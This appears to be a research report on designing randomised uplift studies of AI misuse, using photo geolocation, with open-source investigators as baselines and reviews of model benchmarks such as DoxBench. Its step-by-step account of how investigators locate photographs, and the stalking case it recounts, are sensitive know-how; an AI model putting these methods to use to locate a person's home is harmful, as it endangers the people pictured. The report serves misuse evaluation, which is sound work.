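# Designing human uplift studies for AI misuse with open-source investigators as baselines

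## What an uplift study measures, and why photo geolocation suits it

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than with only the tools they would otherwise use. Researchers have run such studies on office work, teaching and programming, but much of the interest comes from people who worry about misuse and want to know whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, six dealt mainly with biology, and seven tried in some way to estimate what an attacker could do in the worst case. The median study had 110 participants.

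The results of uplift studies matter because AI companies have tied promises to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which depends on whether a model gives a non-expert "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". Nobody can test that directly, because the full task is a crime. It is much easier to learn how to measure uplift properly with geolocation, which means using what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken.

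### Raw capability, uplift and marginal risk

Raw capability is what a model achieves on a task by itself, with no human user and no comparison group. For example, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, might name the right street from a photograph of a woman on her balcony with a strip of street behind her. Most published figures on AI geolocation measure raw capability. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61% of a set of social-media-like photographs within a kilometre of the true location, but only 19% of 3,000 Flickr photographs. Newer models will do better, but the gap between the two sets shows that even measurements of raw capability depend a great deal on how the photographs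 were chosen.

Uplift is the change in people's performance on a task caused by giving them AI in addition to the tools they already have. Suppose a novice, someone who can use the web but has little or no practice at geolocation, uses the same model to find the street in the same photograph. A reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture or for similar ones, might have found a letting agent's advertisement for the same flat in five minutes. If so, the uplift for this novice and this photograph is zero, or at most a few minutes saved.

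Uplift is the difference between how often novices locate photographs with the model and without it, measured over many novices and photographs. In an invented example, novices with ordinary tools (web search, reverse image search, maps, and street-level and satellite imagery) locate 30 photographs in 100. Novices who also have the model locate 45, and the model alone locates 50. Raw capability is then 50% and uplift is 15 percentage points. Here, novices using the model do worse than the model alone, which can happen if they talk themselves out of a correct answer. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend measuring people alone, AI alone and people with AI, partly because otherwise nobody can tell whether the human contributed anything or just passed on the model's output.

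Marginal risk is the harm expected with an AI system available, minus the harm expected without it. The idea owes much to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who applied it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to models whose weights anyone can download. They examined how much such models increase the risk of misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search, and found that past studies of misuse mostly did not establish this. Marginal risk depends on more than uplift. If a stalker could have found the balcony through the letting agent, the model adds no harm in that case, however good its answer. Fifteen points of uplift might add very little harm if hardly any stalkers start from a photograph, but a lot if the model draws in people who would never have tried to locate one by hand.

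The word "uplift" is slightly misleading because it implies a benefit to the user. The change can be zero or negative, and Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer for that reason. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect" and lists several conflicting uses of "uplift", including OpenAI's occasional use of it for the improvement from one model version to the next, with no human involved.

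### Randomised trials, control groups and baselines

Nobody can watch the same person locate the same photograph for the first time twice, once with the model and once without. After one successful attempt the person knows the answer. So researchers compare groups, and the trouble then is how people end up in them. If participants could choose, the ones who picked the model might be keener or better with computers, and might have scored higher anyway. In a randomised trial something equivalent to a coin toss decides. Some novices get the model, and the rest form the control group, the participants who do the task without the AI being tested. Chance spreads patience, sharp eyes and childhood holidays in Galicia roughly evenly over both groups. Everyone gets the same photographs and the same time. The model is then the only systematic difference, so researchers can read a gap in scores as its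 effect, give or take the luck of the draw, which matters less as the groups grow. (Strictly speaking this is the effect of offering the model, since some participants will ignore it.)

The reasoning fails if the control group secretly uses AI too, and anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a clinical trial, where patients who do not receive the drug probably have no way to get it.

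A baseline is a reference level of performance, such as that of experts without AI, against which to judge the size of an uplift. Writers often use the term interchangeably with "control group", but Paskov and colleagues distinguish the two in this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that "baseline" can also mean a measurement of the participants before the trial starts, which cannot replace a control group either.

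In the invented example, the control group scores 30 and the uplift is 15 points. If skilled investigators without AI locate 50 of the same 100 photographs, the model has closed three quarters of the gap between novices and experts. If they locate 90, the same uplift closes only a quarter of the gap, and a reader should probably be less alarmed. It would be a mistake to drop the control group and compare novices who have the model directly with investigators who don't. That comparison (45 against 50, say) mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of years of practice, so it gives no estimate of uplift.

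### The same skill in other hands

Open-source investigators establish facts from publicly available material, often by working out where images come from. Bellingcat, the investigations group founded by Eliot Higgins, pioneered many of the online techniques, which mostly involve matching details in a picture against maps and other imagery. Journalists and human rights researchers use geolocation to check whether a video really shows the place its uploader names. Volunteers also locate photographs of disasters, and *A Decade of PhotoMappers* (2026) draws on ten years of their work. Police use geolocation too. *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026) describes Raven, software previously called GeoSpy, which lets officers match a single interior photograph to a particular property on the rental site Airbnb or the housing site Zillow.

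A stalker can use the same skill to find a victim's home. In the best-known case, which involved no AI model as far as the reports show, Tokyo police arrested a 26-year-old man in September 2019 on suspicion of attacking a young pop singer. According to local media reports cited in RNZ's *Selfie warning* (2019), he told police that he had zoomed in on the reflection in her eyes in a selfie and used Google Street View to identify the railway station it showed. He then waited at the station and followed her home. He had also studied the curtains and the direction of the daylight in videos from inside her apartment to work out which floor she lived on.

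There seems little reason to doubt the main story. The man did not contest the facts in court, and the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, according to Ryall's *Japanese sex pest jailed for stalking pop idol*. The details of his method are less certain, because they come from press accounts of what he said under questioning. A police official confirmed the arrest and its connection with the media reports but would not discuss the investigation, according to Euronews' *Stalker studied pop idol's pupil images to find her location, police say* (2019).

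A vision-language model could have saved this man some time with this photograph, but not much else. A less patient fan might have found her only with a model's help, and we can't tell from this case how many such fans there are. An attacker may also need little precision, since this man identified only a station from the selfie and learned the rest by following her on foot.

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, imitated the case by photographing reflections in car bodies and glass, as part of a collection of 500 pictures from California. Reflections were the hardest type for the models they tested. Given one guess, the models that reason step by step placed about 3.5% of the reflection pictures within 564 metres, the radius that California's privacy law treats as "precise geolocation", compared with roughly 12% of the pictures overall. A determined man with Street View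 had therefore done something that these models mostly could not, though the figures are for 2025 models and have surely changed since.

### Why geolocation suits the method

Geolocation suits this research mainly because the lawful task and the harmful one are nearly the same. An investigator and a stalker would go through much the same steps to locate a balcony from a photograph. Studies of weapons or cyber attacks have to rely on proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the task of concern. Geolocation researchers still need photographs whose subjects have agreed to take part, and their studies do not test what a stalker does after finding the location.

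Answers are also easy to check. A phone can store coordinates with each picture, as the iPhones used by Luo and colleagues did, so researchers who take their own photographs know the true locations. The natural score is the error distance, which is the number of metres between a participant's answer and the true location, so no panel has to judge whether a plan looks workable.

A photo geolocation trial takes hours, while a laboratory study of biology can take weeks. The shorter trial saves money and mostly avoids the risk that the model will change partway through, since developers change their models without warning. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a model that began refusing far more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. If this had happened during a three-month study, some participants would have used a noticeably different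 tool from others. A short trial is less realistic, though, because a stalker can return to the same photograph every evening for a month.

The control group in a photo geolocation study already has strong tools. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, Bellingcat ran 500 geolocation tests in June 2025 and found that Google Lens, Google's image search tool, beat most of the AI models. Three of OpenAI's models did better than Lens, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. An AI model therefore has to improve on something that already works, so uplift could easily be much smaller than the model's raw capability would suggest. When Bellingcat repeated the exercise two months later, Google AI Mode, a feature of Google's search engine, did best, which makes it harder to give a control group web search while keeping AI away from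 it.

Finally, geolocation has many skilled enthusiasts whom researchers can recruit openly. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, and even law-abiding experts can be too expensive. One study described in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues used law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that its computer scientists recruited three of the university's students, including Radu Casapu, the world champion at GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of Street View images. Each received 500 images. The team scored 96% and the best model 90%, though the university's account does not give the distance that counted as correct. The example shows that very good people will take part, although game players differ from investigators, who can use any tool and must be able to prove their answer.

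Uplift is the difference between people's scores with and without a model, so a study needs a control group even if models nearly match champions, as the 90% suggests. Casapu thinks that only a handful of players can still beat some of the top models, and that soon there may be none. He may well be right about pictures from the game, but a better model changes only one of the two scores, and researchers would still have to test how many of the same photographs novices can locate without it. Experts may get faster without becoming more accurate. Higgins, quoted in Willison (2025), compared AI geolocation to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one, "just the same job done quicker".

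The question is how much a vision-language model adds to what a novice can already find with ordinary tools, how that gain compares with the skill of open-source investigators working without AI, and how much extra harm it would lead to. Another question is how much of a study design that can answer this for photographs would also work for biology and cyber attacks, where mistakes have worse consequences and expert baselines are harder to obtain.

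## How investigators locate a photograph, and how accurate people are

Researchers need to know how good open-source investigators are without an AI model before they can judge how much of the gap between novices and investigators the model closes. Investigators publish guides and explain their findings step by step, so their methods are easy to study, but it is much harder to find out how often they succeed and how long they take. A few experiments have measured something similar, but they tested game players, untrained crowds, or professionals doing only part of the job.

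### The steps, in a case from Libya

In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, an alleged commander in the Libyan National Army, over mass executions in or near Benghazi. The evidence came from social media. Bellingcat's *How a Werfalli Execution Site Was Geolocated* (2017) explains how investigators found the site of one execution from a Facebook video. They worked mostly from still frames, so the steps are close to those for locating a photograph. Apart from the people and a white car, the frames show only desert, two sand tracks, a few low hills and some bushes.

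Investigators usually start with the context: who posted the picture and what they say about it. They also check the metadata, the information that a camera stores with the file, which may include coordinates. *GroundTruth* (Venkatagiri, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, 2019) reports that most social media platforms strip metadata from uploads to protect privacy, so investigators concentrate on what the picture shows. Coordinates that someone posts alongside a picture must still be verified, as investigators had to do in Bellingcat's *Stunt Geolocation* (2015) for a photograph of a military command vehicle posted with coordinates in the Russian town of Rossosh. In the Libyan case, the video mentioned a date, 17 July 2017, and the warrant had already limited the search to the Benghazi area. The uploader had also posted other videos, which later turned out to be the most useful context.

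Investigators next look for visible clues. Road signs, business names and phone numbers are the best, because anyone can look them up. Aric Toler of Bellingcat, quoted in PetaPixel's *A Russian Missile Crew Was Geolocated From Just This Photo* (2022), sorts the rest into two types. Big-picture details, such as an entrance with steps on three sides, might show up on a satellite image and can guide a search. Micro-details, such as a pattern in the brickwork, are usually too small to see on a satellite image but can confirm a match later. The Libyan video had no signs. It showed some grey concrete buildings on the horizon for less than a second and, about a minute later, a fence of poles.

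A Twitter user then pointed out that the sand looked greyer than in most of Benghazi, where it is more orange or yellow, and suggested the southwest. That part of the city had many unfinished concrete buildings, including a Chinese-built development of 25,000 homes where the civil war had stopped work in 2011. A photograph of the development looked much like the horizon in the video. This narrowed the investigators' search from the city to one district, but the district contained hundreds of nearly identical buildings.

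Shadows can also help narrow the search. Amnesty International's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) describes a set of videos from the Tigray region of Ethiopia in which the light fades from one clip to the next. This meant it was late afternoon, so the investigators could work out which way the shadows ran on a map and rule out many of the possible cliff edges.

A reverse image search can sometimes avoid most of this work by finding a captioned copy of the picture online, but often it finds nothing. The Conflict Intelligence Team, an investigative group, had a photograph from the war in eastern Ukraine that someone had flipped left to right. The group flipped it back and searched Google's images without success. It made progress by collecting other photographs of a distinctive armoured vehicle until local people recognised a building in one of them. Investigators may also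 search for one part of a picture. Venkatagiri and colleagues imagine an expert who searches for an unfamiliar logo and finds that the company has offices in three Austrian cities, which leaves only those cities to check.

If the clues run out, investigators turn to satellite imagery. Many of them first draw an aerial diagram, a sketch of how the scene would look from directly above. This is difficult because a photograph taken at head height compresses distances and hides whatever stands behind the first row of buildings. One expert quoted in *Supporting Image Geolocation with Diagramming and Crowdsourcing* (Kohler, Purviance and Luther, 2017) said that this distortion easily confuses beginners. The investigator then compares the diagram with the satellite imagery, patch by patch. Exposing the Invisible, a guide for investigators, calls this "brute force" and says that it takes a lot of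 patience and a keen eye.

In the Libyan case, the investigators avoided most of the brute-force searching. They first worked out where three of the uploader's earlier videos were filmed, all in the same housing development. Based on Bellingcat's published coordinates, all three locations were within about 550 metres of the execution site. One video showed a long fence of poles north of the buildings. The investigators followed the fence west and then south on satellite imagery until they reached an open area where dirt tracks crossed just as they did in the execution video.

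Finally, investigators confirm the match with features they did not use to find the location. Bushes, a hill and both tracks were in the right places. Satellite images from 11 and 14 July showed bare ground at the spot, and one from 17 July showed about fifteen dark marks where the bodies lay in the video. For the Russian missile unit, PetaPixel reports that the decisive evidence was a picture a roofer had taken eight years later from the opposite side of the courtyard. The number of stairs, the colour of the bricks, the barred windows and the gutter drain matched. Bellingcat (2022) also compared white walls reflected in the building's glass with similar reflections in a Russian defence ministry video. First Draft's *How to get started in online investigations with open-source information* explains that investigators often present a match by placing the photograph beside the satellite view,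 with coloured boxes around the features that agree.

Other people have to be able to repeat an investigator's steps and reach the same answer, sometimes in court. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* warns that even a correct location does not prove that the footage is genuine. A stalker does not have to convince anyone else. The man who followed the Japanese singer home could test his guess about the station by going there and waiting. A study that compares the speeds of investigators and attackers should therefore allow for the time investigators spend on proof that attackers don't need.

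### Memory, patience and practice

The steps draw on different abilities. Mehta, North and Luther (2016), in *An Exploratory Study of Human Performance in Image Geolocation Tasks*, asked people to think aloud while they worked out where a scene was. Internal knowledge, which participants already had, mattered most at the start, when they were choosing a continent or country. One experienced player saw a speed limit of 25, decided that this was too slow for kilometres per hour, and concluded that the desert scene was in the United States. External knowledge, which participants looked up during the task, mattered more towards the end, when they had to get from a country to a town and a street.

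Novices tended to start searching the web almost immediately, which sometimes worked very well. One could not identify the language he was looking at, but he found a building with an English name, looked it up, and learned that it was a bank based in Bangkok. Another saw cattle and decided that the scene could not be in the American Southwest, though it was in Nevada. The novice who had found the bank became convinced that the same scene was in Colorado. He then misread a sign for Route 401 as Route 40, which does pass through Colorado, and took this as confirmation.

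Remembered knowledge therefore matters most for narrowing the region. Reverse image search and the satellite search need patience and tools, and a novice has the tools from the first day. Drawing the diagram and recognising a match from above need a sense of space that seems to come mainly with practice. A vision-language model could most obviously supply the remembered knowledge, and one that can browse maps by itself might also do some of the slow searching.

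### Game players and novices

Mehta and colleagues also measured how well their participants did. They combined six climate zones, from tundra to tropics, with high or low population density and with English or another language, which gave 24 types of place. For each type, they picked a random location with a Google Street View panorama, excluding any with an obvious landmark. Six novices, mostly students, tried two scenes each, and nine experts tried three each. Everyone had up to 20 minutes per scene and could use search engines.

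Novices' answers were on average 285.53 kilometres from the true location and took 17.3 minutes per scene, compared with 28.2 kilometres and 11.6 minutes for experts. Experts were thus ten times closer in about two thirds of the time. They very likely are faster and more accurate than novices, but the size of the gap is much less certain. Mehta and colleagues give only averages, and a few very bad answers can greatly increase an average distance. The novices made just twelve attempts, so eleven perfect answers and one miss of about 3,400 kilometres would have produced the same figure. The 20-minute limit also hides part of the difference in speed, since the novices' average time suggests that several of them ran out of time.

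The experts' 28.2 kilometres is also a poor baseline for misuse. Novices who matched it with the help of AI would have closed the whole gap with experts by this measure, yet their typical answer could still be in the wrong town. For somebody who fears a stalker, the important measure is how many answers fall within walking distance of the home, which the averages do not show.

Another difficulty is that these experts were game players rather than investigators. Mehta and colleagues recruited them from an online GeoGuessr forum, and they had played 125 games each on average. Some people are surely both, but players and investigators practise different things. Players see a scene that Google's cameras have photographed, guess within minutes, and score points for being close, without having to prove their answer. Investigators work from whatever picture a source has sent, quite possibly of a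 courtyard or a patch of desert that no camera car has visited, and may spend days on it. An answer that is only close might be useless to a journalist, and a confident wrong answer can do real damage. Investigators can also decline to answer, whereas the game always rewards a guess.

The players in this experiment could also move along the road. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that real geolocation mostly uses static images, so they concentrated on how people read the scene. Still, being able to move to the next signpost gives players an advantage over someone working from a photograph.

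The rules of a test may affect accuracy more than whether the players are called experts. Kohler and colleagues mention an earlier contest in which ten expert GeoGuessr players competed against PlaNet, an early geolocation program. The players' median errors ranged from 1,100 to 2,300 kilometres, compared with an average of 28.2 kilometres for the players in the study by Mehta and colleagues. Presumably the two tests allowed very different amounts of time, movement and searching, because ordinary differences in skill are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Champions of the game, like the three students Georgia Tech recruited, are even better, but their scores have the same limits as a guide to what investigators can do.

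### Crowds and professionals

Kohler and colleagues studied only the satellite search and tested whether untrained people could do some of it for an expert. They recruited 1,080 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and split them evenly between two experiments. Each worker saw 16 squares of satellite imagery, one of which contained the right place, and marked each square as a possible match or not. The places were in Brasília, Charlotte and Los Angeles. The researchers grouped the workers in threes and kept a square if any member thought it might match, because they considered losing the right square far worse than keeping a wrong one.

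The first experiment compared aerial diagrams with different amounts of detail. The second compared a diagram with the photograph itself.

| What the workers saw | Groups that kept the right square | Wrong squares kept, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: low-detail diagram | 91.7% | 64.1% |
| Experiment 1: medium-detail diagram | 98.3% | 42.3% |
| Experiment 1: high-detail diagram | 91.7% | 50.8% |
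| Experiment 2: diagram only | 98.3% | 51.3% |
| Experiment 2: diagram and photograph | 90.0% | 48.0% |
| Experiment 2: photograph only | 78.3% | 47.0% |

Groups with only the diagram kept the right square more often than groups with only the photograph. This supports the investigators' view that translating a photograph into a view from above is a large part of the difficulty. It was the only clear difference, and the others could easily be due to chance.

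The 98.3% does not measure how accurately novices geolocate, because these groups also kept about half of the wrong squares. A typical group returned the right square along with seven or eight false positives, which helps an expert who would otherwise have to check all 16 but does not locate the photograph. The diagrams were also unrealistically good. A member of the research team drew them from the satellite imagery, which is possible only for someone who already knows where the photograph was taken. Venkatagiri and colleagues describe the experiment as an upper bound on what crowds can do, which seems right.

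In a small pilot, *GroundTruth* (Kohler, Purviance and Luther, 2017) had four professional investigators draw the diagrams themselves. Each had one session of 30 to 40 minutes to locate three photographs, with a crowd searching alongside them. The best of the four located all three in time.

Venkatagiri and colleagues then ran the full study with 11 professionals and 567 crowd workers. The professionals came from journalism, policing, human rights work, and military and financial intelligence. All had done this sort of work every week for at least a year. Each picked one of 24 Street View images, which the researchers had selected to have the same mix of climates, densities and languages as the study by Mehta and colleagues. The researchers gave the professionals a very large hint by marking out a search area 240 to 300 times the size of the area in the picture and telling them that the answer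 was inside it. Each professional drew a diagram, the system divided the search area into a grid, and the professional and the crowd searched it at the same time for up to 30 minutes.

In ten of the sessions, the correct location was in the search area. Six professionals chose exactly the right square, and the other four chose squares about 100, 200, 400 and 700 metres away. Since the grids had at least 144 squares, luck cannot explain these results. The times ranged from 2 to 29 minutes. Four of the professionals found the place in six minutes or less, before the crowd had reported on the right square, so the crowd can't have helped them much beyond ruling out other areas.

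The crowd did worse than in the earlier experiments. It wrongly ruled out the right square in three of ten sessions and eliminated 43% of the search area on average. The areas were larger this time, but it probably mattered more that the people who drew the diagrams did not know the location. One professional drew features that were in neither the photograph nor the satellite imagery, and no crowd worker marked the right square as a match, although the professional still found the location.

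The professionals' mistakes are more interesting for a study of uplift. One of them looked at the right square and thought it might match, but rejected it because some features looked wrong from the satellite's angle. He ended up 700 metres away. In the eleventh session, the search area deliberately excluded the correct location. After six minutes, the professional in that session said he thought he had found it, but that it would be hard to confirm without better and more recent imagery. One session can't give a false positive rate, and he had been led to expect an answer. But the session shows that an experienced person can find a convincing match in the wrong place, and that a test in which every photograph has a findable answer will never detect this.

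These results do not provide a baseline for investigators. No two professionals worked on the same image, so their performance cannot be compared. The images came without context, whereas context brought the Libyan investigation to within a few hundred metres. The hint removed the need to narrow the search from the whole world to a town. Every professional also had help from a crowd. Venkatagiri and colleagues say they could not measure experts working alone, because the task normally takes hours to days and the experts did not have the time.

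*OSINT Research Studios* (Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther, 2024), a later project from the same line of research, taught 30 students open-source investigation for a semester and then had them assist five professionals with real cases. The professionals called the sessions productive and praised the speed and quality of the students' work. This suggests that beginners can become useful to investigators within a few months, but the evaluation was qualitative and does not show how accurate they become. Anyone who recruits "novices" from a university should probably ask whether they have taken a course like this one.

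### What the published record leaves out

Investigators' methods are well documented, but their skill levels are not. None of these studies gives a distribution of investigators' accuracy or speed (for example, the share of photographs that a typical investigator can locate within 100 metres in four hours, and how much the best and worst differ), and none has turned up elsewhere. The most likely sources are training courses, certification schemes and public challenges, such as the geolocation challenge that First Draft offered its readers. These must produce scores of some kind, and somebody may have published them.

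Published investigations don't show how accurate people usually are, because people write up the cases they solve. Bellingcat is more open than most, reporting that investigators had located four of the seven execution sites covered by the arrest warrant by the time of its article. That gives a rough success rate, but only for a crowd of volunteers working together on seven difficult videos with no time limit. Speeds also vary enormously. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* describes a Bellingcat investigation that needed 19 months to find a Ukrainian military camp. Satellite imagery alone was not enough, because many of the camps were not visible or showed only early construction. An average that included such a case would be a poor estimate of what an investigator can do in a normal afternoon.

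Two teams investigated the Tigray videos independently, and their locations differed by about 250 metres. One team was Amnesty International working with the broadcaster CNN, and the other was BBC Africa Eye, Bellingcat and Newsy. Amnesty International attributes much of the uncertainty to Google Earth's terrain model, which was too coarse to show small ridges and gullies, and tried to make up for this by rebuilding the landscape in 3D. Neither team could visit the site, so the 250 metres measures only their disagreement and doesn't show which was closer. The videos were also filmed on a remote mountainside, and two teams locating a city street would probably agree to within a few metres.

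Amnesty International considered such high precision unnecessary because both teams had established the general location, which was enough to report on the killings. But in a town, an error of 250 metres could put a stalker several streets from the right door. The accuracy investigators need depends on their purpose, and they have had no particular reason to record whether their answers would fall within the harm threshold, the error distance below which an answer would let someone find the person or home.

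Some newsrooms and research groups may already have better data. One professional in the study by Venkatagiri and colleagues said that he and his colleagues generally "double blind" each other, meaning they work on the footage separately and compare answers only at the end. Records of those comparisons would be a very good start on measuring reliability, if anyone kept and released them.

Until then, an uplift study that uses investigators as its baseline has to measure their performance itself, on the same photographs as the novices and without AI. This is expensive but feasible. Venkatagiri and colleagues paid $75 for a 90-minute session, or $50 an hour. At that rate, having 30 investigators spend four hours on each of ten photographs would take 1,200 hours and cost $60,000. A limit of 30 minutes per photograph would reduce the cost to $7,500, but the baseline would then be what an investigator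 can do in half an hour, which could be much less than they could do in a day.

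## What models do alone, and why that is not uplift

Because there is no good record of how accurate investigators are, researchers who test AI models on geolocation have compared them with whatever was available: paid online workers, champion GeoGuessr players and, in one series of tests, Google Lens. The models easily beat the online workers and come close to the champions. These tests measure what the models can do alone. None of them had people locate photographs with a model's help, so they don't measure uplift, and several other mismatches make it hard even to guess the uplift from them.

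### Online workers

The test closest to misuse is DoxBench, the set of 500 Californian photographs that includes the reflection pictures. Luo and colleagues worked in six cities, from Sacramento to San Diego, and staged more than 100 scenes, posing for selfies or for someone else's camera. They made a point of including details such as house numbers and number plates, so the photographs may be easier to locate than those people usually post.

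For a human comparison, researchers recruited 268 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They defined a non-expert as someone who can search the internet but has less than six months' experience of geolocation. The workers' median error was 37.22 kilometres, compared with 4.35 kilometres for OpenAI's GPT-5. The workers placed 6.01% of the photographs within 564 metres of the true location, and GPT-5 placed 17.40%.

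Somebody who recognised Los Angeles but not the neighbourhood would be off by about 37 kilometres. An error of four kilometres is much better, but still too large to find someone's home. The 564-metre figure is therefore more useful for judging misuse, and it depends a lot on the type of photograph. On average, the models' success rate was 11 percentage points lower for pictures taken in or right beside a home, with nobody identifiable in them, than for pictures of a person in public. It was almost 3 points lower still for pictures of a person at home, so the overall rate probably overstates what GPT-5 could do with the woman on her balcony.

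Luo and colleagues also let the models give three guesses, which raised GPT-5's rate to 22.03%. A stalker could well check three places, but the results include no three-guess figure for the workers, and comparing a model's three attempts with a person's one would be unfair.

No worker in the experiment had a model to use, so it doesn't show that these models substantially lower the barrier for non-experts. The researchers conclude that they do, which may be true. The workers may also have done worse than a motivated novice would with ordinary tools. People paid for small online tasks have little reason to spend an evening comparing rooftops on satellite imagery, as a stalker might. If a determined novice could locate 15% of these photographs without a model, GPT-5's advantage would almost disappear.

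### Game champions

The contest in which Georgia Tech reported 96% for its players and 90% for the best model tested whether they could name the right country. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used 500 scenes from GeoGuessr maps. The three champions named the right country for 97.33%, 96.67% and 90.00% of their scenes, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so for 91.20%.

All three players described the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among them. The players' percentages probably come from the shared set, because they correspond to whole numbers of scenes out of 150, while the models' percentages cover all 500. With so few scenes, the gap between Gemini and the weakest champion could easily be luck. The players also used some clues that a phone photograph would not contain, such as the game's camera quality and the Street View car. Identifying the country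 is also a very low standard for misuse, because it tells a stalker almost nothing about where someone lives.

In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured distance instead. They took 42 rounds from the 2023 and 2024 finals of the GeoGuessr world championship and recorded the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round. They then tested 23 models in an offline copy of Street View, where a model could turn the camera, zoom in and move along the road. The game gives up to 5,000 points per round, with more points for closer guesses. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, which corresponds to an error of about 207 kilometres. The human guesses averaged 4,770 points, or about 70 kilometres.

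The finalists had one minute per round and clicked on a map. The models had up to 40 steps but no map, so they had to give coordinates from memory. Mao and colleagues call the human score "a reference point, not a matched comparison", and add that taking the better of two guesses makes it higher than a single expert's would be. The extra time probably helped the models and the lack of a map probably hurt them, but the scores don't show which mattered more. A novice using the same model would have a map, and could turn a street name into an exact position in seconds.

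The points are also nearly useless at short range. Under the formula that Mao and colleagues use, an answer five kilometres off loses only about 17 of the 5,000 points, so a model could improve from the wrong side of a city to the right street and its score would hardly change.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the stronger claim that the best models were approaching superhuman ability at geolocating outdoor photographs. Its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test with 6,000 photographs from Flickr, in which the models had no search engine or other tools. The best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37.0 kilometres and placed 23.7% of the photographs within one kilometre. In data from 458 GeoGuessr duels, the top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 kilometres.

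The players had never seen the Flickr photographs, though. They had guessed the locations of Street View scenes, in which they could look around and move, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has no human baseline for its own pictures. An error distance is only meaningful when compared with other people's or models' errors on the same photographs. The online workers in DoxBench, for example, had a median error of 37.22 kilometres, almost identical to Mythos Preview's. Comparing that with the players' error would imply, implausibly, that the workers were four times as accurate as the world's best players. The DoxBench photographs came from six Californian cities, so anyone who guessed the right city couldn't be very far out.

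Anthropic's results also show how little a median can reveal about misuse. Its Opus 5 model placed 18.0% of the photographs within a kilometre, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, placed 16.7%, so the two were about equally useful for somebody who needs the right part of town. Yet the median error was 181 kilometres for Opus 5, less than half the 385 kilometres for Kimi K3.

Fact-checkers at the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) tried to verify Anthropic's claim with ten photographs from their colleagues' phones, taken in ten countries. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) reports that the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 kilometres, which the fact-checkers compared with the same 151 kilometres from the game. ChatGPT placed six of the ten photographs within a kilometre, but the median would have been more than ten kilometres if it had got two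 of those six badly wrong. The fact-checkers themselves warn that they used few photographs and ran the test only once.

When the testers scored the answers with the game's points, ChatGPT ranked below both Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, and GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service. These two were less precise on most of the photographs but more consistent across different types. So even the models' ranking depended on whether the testers cared more about getting precise answers or avoiding very large errors, and precise answers matter most for a stalker's purposes.

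### Google Lens

A person without AI would probably start with a reverse image search, and Bellingcat's 2025 tests are the only ones here that include such a tool. In June 2025, Bellingcat gave 20 models 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, from every continent, and used Google Lens as a control. The three OpenAI models that beat Lens were o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, according to Columbia Journalism Review, but The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that their margin was small.

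The margin over Lens is a better guide to possible uplift than the margin over champions, since most people have Lens on their phones and few can ask a champion. But a person using ordinary tools can do more than run Lens. After finding a similar picture, they can read the caption, open a map and check the street from above. A control group that does all this should locate more photographs than Lens alone, and the models' small lead could disappear.

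Bellingcat repeated the test in August 2025 with 24 models. According to GIJN, which republished the results, the testers dropped five of the photographs because they had already appeared in an article, so a model might have found them online. The testers scored each answer from 0 to 10. An answer could earn a 10 by naming the right neighbourhood, trail or landmark, which might be enough to start an investigation but would often leave a stalker with hundreds of homes to check. With 20 photographs, a single one could change a model's average by up to half a point.

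Google AI Mode, the winner this time, was the only model to recognise the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models had picked the right country but chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. GPT-5, then newly released, put the beach in France and did clearly worse overall than o4-mini-high, the June winner. Within two months of that win, OpenAI had withdrawn o4-mini-high from its users.

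By October 2026 the models had improved a great deal. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) describes Bellingcat's third round, which used 52 photographs that had never appeared online. This round used harder pictures than before and asked for a single set of coordinates. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within a kilometre, and the best placed more than half within 25 kilometres. None came close to finding the exact spot every time.

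Ten out of 52 is 19%, but with so few photographs the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 32%. That range includes the 24% that Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview, but not the six out of ten that the Chinese fact-checkers found for ChatGPT on pictures that were probably easier.

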